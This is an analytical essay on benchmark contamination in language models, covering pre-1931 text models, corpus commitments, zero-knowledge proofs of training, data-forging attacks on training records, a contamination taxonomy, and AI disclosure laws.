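*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. A modern twin with the same architecture was trained on web text using the same amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

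They then tested pairs of old-text and modern models on Python problems, with a few example functions in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones but improved with size. Their correct solutions were all either single lines or small changes to an example. One prompt contained a function that encodes text by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoder. Talkie copied the encoder and changed `+ 5` to `- 5`.

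Levine and colleagues take this as evidence that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but the prompt supplied everything except the minus sign. A model that gets such a change right in only 1% of attempts would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The result is stronger evidence that the model didn't recall Python code from training than that it can program.

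Talkie isn't free of contamination, although Levine and colleagues call models of this kind "contamination-free by construction". It can give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and some about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can enter such a corpus when a document has the wrong date, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. The researchers filtered the corpus for anachronistic n-grams, but some later text remained.

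These leaks hardly affect the Python test, since knowing about the United Nations doesn't help a model write a decoder. They matter more for another experiment, in which the researchers measured how surprising descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to talkie. Events after 1930 were more surprising, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. One reason the 1930s and 1940s were less surprising than those two decades may be that talkie's training data included text about them.

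How much worse a model predicts later text is not a reliable sign of leaks either. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models on text from before and after their cutoff dates. Talkie needs 41% more bits per byte for the later text, and Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff, needs 42% more. For TimeCapsuleLLM, with an 1875 cutoff, the increase is only 19%. That could be because later text leaked into its corpus, but the model is also small and predicts the earlier text poorly.

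Keeping later knowledge out also makes the model weaker. Old documents have to be transcribed from paper, and Levine and colleagues found that modern transcription models sometimes insert modern facts. They therefore used older software, which makes many more mistakes. In their experiments, a model trained on the older software's raw output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. These errors, rather than the age of its sources, may explain some of talkie's disadvantage against its twin.

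Fine-tuning can also introduce later knowledge. To turn talkie into a chatbot, the researchers used one version of Anthropic's Claude to judge its replies and another to hold conversations with it. After similar training, an earlier version of talkie started to answer in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. A test of discovery should therefore use the model from before fine-tuning. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing talkie* that the team hadn't yet published the corpus, although Levine said they would do their best to share it or the scripts to rebuild it. Until they do, outsiders have to look for leaks by questioning the model, as they would with a commercial one.

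Michael Hla's GPT-1900, with 3.29 billion parameters, goes back further, to nineteenth-century physics. Posting as mhla, he says in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard version "includes some post-1900 data". He therefore trained a stricter version, starting from a base model trained only on pre-1900 text and then making five passes over physics texts he had filtered for anachronisms. The next stages are fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. If a modern model or answer key determines the rewards, the reinforcement learning can itself teach the model post-1900 physics.

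The standard version can't provide clean evidence of discovery, because one misdated textbook could contain the theory the model is supposed to find. The stricter version removes the known problem, but somebody would still need to search its corpus after any apparent success.

### How close a source has to be

Suppose a model trained only on text from before 1900 arrived at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Its corpus could still include the 1887 Michelson-Morley experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and George FitzGerald's 1889 suggestion that moving objects contract. Historians disagree about how much of relativity was already present in such work. A search of the corpus would show exactly what the model was trained on, but not how much of the theory the model had worked out itself.

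The same difficulty arises with ordinary benchmarks. A corpus may contain the dolphin problem with "fourth" instead of "quarter", or only separate lessons on fractions, units and percentages. Many cases fall between these extremes, such as QA-base's legitimate practice questions, which differ from the test questions but may require the same methods.

An evaluator with an open corpus can set an explicit threshold for how similar a text must be to a test problem before it counts as a source, remove every text above that threshold, and train the model again. If the new model still solves the problem, it didn't need any of the removed texts. Anyone who thinks the threshold should have been lower can repeat the experiment with a lower one, if they have enough computing power.

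## Whether a developer can prove what was not in the training data

When a corpus is closed, only the developer can search it. To prove that a text was not in the training data, the developer has to show that its list of training data is complete and that the text isn't on it. It also has to convince a verifier, such as a benchmark's owner or a regulator, who may not be allowed to see the data. The developer can use existing cryptography to prove that a text is missing from a list, but proving that the list is complete is much harder.

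### Committing to the corpus

A developer can *commit* to a corpus by publishing a short code that fixes its contents without revealing them. The usual tool is a hash tree. The developer hashes each document, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code, the root, is left. Changing one letter in any document changes the root, so a developer who publishes the root before training can't alter the corpus afterwards without the change being detectable.

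The developer can make absence provable by sorting the documents' hashes numerically. Suppose four documents have the hashes 12, 37, 58 and 91, and a test problem has the hash 45. The developer reveals 37 and 58, along with the codes that connect them to the root. These show that 37 and 58 are neighbours, so no document has the hash 45. With 4 billion documents, each path to the root has 32 codes of 32 bytes, so the proof takes up about 2 kilobytes. The verifier also needs to know that the entire tree is sorted, since otherwise the developer could have put 45 after 91.

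*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) uses such a tree to prove that a record has been removed from the training set at someone's request. The developer keeps a tree of removed records, and a path to a record in it serves as the proof. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a certificate for a whole training run. The developer can add entries to the certificate but can't change old ones. Verifiers can use it to check whether a sample was in the training data, and the paper gives test-set contamination as an example. They can check for test data this way in models with public weights, but not in models available only through an API.

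These proofs work only for exact text. Changing "quarter" to "fourth" in the dolphin problem produces an unrelated hash, so the developer could truthfully prove that the original is absent even if the corpus contains the altered version and its answer. Hashing every run of eight words would detect this version but not a thorough paraphrase, and the hashes for a corpus of 30 trillion tokens would take up hundreds of terabytes.

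### Retraining parts of the run

A developer could commit to one list of documents and then train on others as well. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check that a list and a model belong together:

1. The developer hashes every training text, joins these hashes to a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed.
2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the texts. Changing any text produces an unrelated order.
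3. The developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights during training.
4. The verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and tests whether each checkpoint fits the texts that supposedly came before it.
5. The verifier repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and compares the results with the saved weights.

The test in step 4 uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the researchers calculate

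M(d, W) = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on d.

A model's measured memorisation of a text should jump at the first checkpoint after it has trained on that text. Testing 1% of the texts takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, not counting retraining. In experiments with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the tests detected records that joined two different training runs and checkpoints made by blending others.

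This test can't find undeclared texts, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. Retraining can find them if there is enough undeclared text. Choi and colleagues detected computer code added to a single segment between checkpoints when it made up 5% of the segment's 490 million or so tokens, which is about 25 million tokens. If each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems takes up 200 tokens with its solution, the whole test set has about 264,000 tokens, roughly a hundredth as many. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't catch small additions, which seriously limits its use for detecting contamination.

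The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. The verifier needs access to the whole corpus and hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

### Proving the training without showing the data

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the developer would commit to the data and the weights, then prove that training on the data produced the weights. The verifier would learn only that this claim is true, without seeing the corpus.

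Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Much of training consists of multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a long sum. In each round of the *sumcheck* method, the verifier sends a random number, and the developer's reply halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, after which the verifier compares one remaining value with the committed data. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime of around 2²⁵⁴, so the probability that a false sum passes is about 10⁻⁷⁵.

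Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. In 2023, *zkDL* could prove a training step for a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, reached 13 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. Proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, and preparing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took under 4 seconds. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report 17 to 31 seconds a step but don't give the size of the model.

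Fine-tuning proofs start from an already trained model, so they don't cover the data that model was trained on. Extending them to a full training run would take an enormous amount of computation. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a proof for Soofi S, which took 253,000 GPU-hours to train, would occupy 10,000 processors for nearly three years. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that the computation such proofs require grows in proportion to the number of training steps.

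In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also consider step-by-step proofs impractical for large language models. Although they call their system a proof of training, it proves a finished model's score. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer proves how well the model did. This takes 131 seconds for the parts of a 13-billion-parameter model that the prototype covers. The developer can't adapt the model after seeing the questions, but the questions may already have been in the training corpus.

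*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis, comes closest to what a benchmark's owner needs. Its example is a bank that suspects a company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records. The company proves that it trained the model on a committed dataset, and an auditor learns which of the company's records belong to the bank without seeing their contents. If a benchmark's owner took the bank's place, both the test and the training corpus could stay secret.

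Each membership check takes 4.5 milliseconds and uses 20 kilobytes of storage, so a billion documents would need about 52 days on one machine and 20 terabytes. But Sharma's system handles only linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a language model. It also uses one commitment to prove the training and another to check membership, and does not ensure that the two contain the same data, so a dishonest company could have one dataset checked and train on another. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

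Even a complete system of this kind would compare only exact records. To cover paraphrases, the developer would have to run a language model over the corpus and prove what it found. The fastest system in Xia and colleagues' comparison proves 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that speed, one processor would take about 18,000 years to process 30 trillion tokens, and the proof would show only that this model had found no paraphrase.

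### Forged training records

A verifier cannot establish what was left out of the training data from the weights and checkpoints alone, because different data can produce the same weights. In each training step, a model processes a batch of examples, and the average of the changes computed for each example determines how the weights move. Suppose a model has a single weight, and the changes computed for three examples are 1, 3 and 8. The average is 4. Three other examples with changes of 2, 4 and 6 have the same average, so a developer who trained on the first three can claim to have trained on the others.

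Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this *forging*. The forger keeps the real checkpoints and replaces each batch that contains an unwanted example with one that leads to nearly the same result. A verifier accepts a step if

distance(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where wᵢ and wᵢ₊₁ are successive checkpoints, xᵢ is the claimed batch, and g is the training rule. The tolerance ε allows for rounding differences between computers, and the forger only has to stay within it. The researchers concluded that neither the weights nor a record of how they changed can prove that an example was absent.

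Forging is harder in practice. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues repeated honest training steps to measure ordinary rounding differences (*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, 2024). When they forged whole batches at standard precision, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as these differences, so a careful verifier would notice. With bfloat16, a less precise number format common in training language models, the errors were still about 100 times as large.

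Hiding a leaked test problem is easier than replacing a whole batch, because the forger may need to change only one example. When Suliman and colleagues replaced one example in 100 using bfloat16, some errors were no larger than ordinary rounding differences. But the forger would have to succeed every time the example appeared, and the errors varied widely during training. The largest model they tested had only 5.7 million parameters, so it isn't clear how well the results apply to language models.

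A verifier with the original hardware and software can demand that recomputed weights match exactly. Suliman and colleagues got identical weights when they fixed the order of operations and used the same type of processor, but not when they changed the processor type. They suspect that finding a valid batch that matches exactly may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this with mathematical limits on how much data could serve as a forgery, although it assumes smoother functions than many networks use. *zkUnlearner* (2025) extends a zero-knowledge system with defences against two known forging methods.

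Choi and colleagues' seed makes forging harder still. Removing a test problem from the list changes the seed, and with it the order of all the other texts, so a forger would have to replace more than a few batches. This only works if the developer uses the seed from the start, so it can't help with models that are already trained.

### Leaks that a proof about the corpus would miss

A developer could honestly commit to everything in its corpus and still not know that some of it reveals a test's questions. Developers train models on text that other models wrote, and a model that has memorised a benchmark may reproduce its problems in new words. They also buy data, and a supplier who has to deliver thousands of hard mathematics problems may base some on a well-known test. Users' conversations are another source of leaked questions, because they include the ones evaluators use to test models.

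A developer can tune a model towards a test by keeping the version that scores best, and this leaves no trace in the training data. To detect it, an outsider would need a record of every evaluation the developer ran.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination into five types according to what reaches the model. The table also covers how far a proof about a committed corpus could rule out each type.

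| Type | What reaches the model | Example | What a proof could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test problem in any form | The dolphin problem, translated | Exact copies, but not most paraphrases |
| Derivative | The source of the problem | The case report behind a medical question | Exact copies of sources that the benchmark's owner lists |
| Temporal | The later outcome | A report that a gene causes a disease, when the question asks for a prediction | Documents after a certain date, if the dates are reliable |
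| Distributional | The pattern of the problem | Thousands of similar problems about other animals | Very little, since no single text is the source |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | A web page that the model finds | Nothing, because the answer doesn't come from the corpus |

The researchers argue that keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. Their classification is useful because it separates problems that need different remedies. However, tuning towards a test doesn't fit it easily, because this can happen without any text about the test entering the training data.

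Two outside coders applied the scheme to 41 documents, including developers' reports on their models, benchmark papers and evaluations by third parties. None of the documents addressed all five types. Only 5% fully described how the evaluators had controlled for direct contamination, and none did so for derivative contamination. The coders looked at the first capability score in each document, so some developers may have given more detail about other tests.

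The coders often disagreed. The study measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which in its basic version is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases in which the coders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Across the scheme's eight items, which include the five types, κ ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. Some of these low values are misleading. For derivative contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of documents, but κ was 0 because they marked almost every document "absent", so chance alone would produce about as much agreement. The disagreement over acquired contamination is more serious, because the coders often couldn't agree on whether the type applied at all.

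The finding that no document covers all five types is more reliable than the individual percentages, because only a document that fully described all five would overturn it. The researchers propose a form on which evaluators mark each type as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. Evaluators who mark a type "unknown" should say whether nobody outside the developer can check, nobody has checked, or the developer is withholding the information. The form still relies on honest reporting.

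### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the most heavily used web domains, generally the top 10% by amount of content collected. They must also state whether they used licensed data, users' data or text generated by other models. They give the amount of data only in broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text. They don't have to list individual pages, so an outsider who finds quora.com on the list still can't tell whether the question about b + 7 and 9b + 7 was in the corpus.

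California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system. The summary must cover 12 points, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected the data, whether it bought or licensed any of it, and whether it used synthetic data. The law does not require a developer to say whether it searched the data for test problems or how many it found.

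Developers have good reasons not to publish a whole corpus. Competitors could copy their choice and proportions of data, which may have taken years of experiments to work out. Licences may forbid republication, as with the newspaper archives in Soofi S's corpus, and web text contains personal information. A detailed list of sources could also help someone plant harmful text where a developer will collect it. Some developers object even to publishing summaries. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Developers also keep data secret because they fear copyright claims, but the public has less reason to accept secrecy on those grounds.

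These reasons hardly apply to the results of a search for test problems. A developer can state which benchmarks it searched for, which stages of training it checked, what thresholds it used, and how many matches it removed, as Li did for a small open model. This would reveal very little about the rest of the corpus. If the developer had also published a commitment before training, an auditor with confidential access could later repeat the search on the same list of documents.
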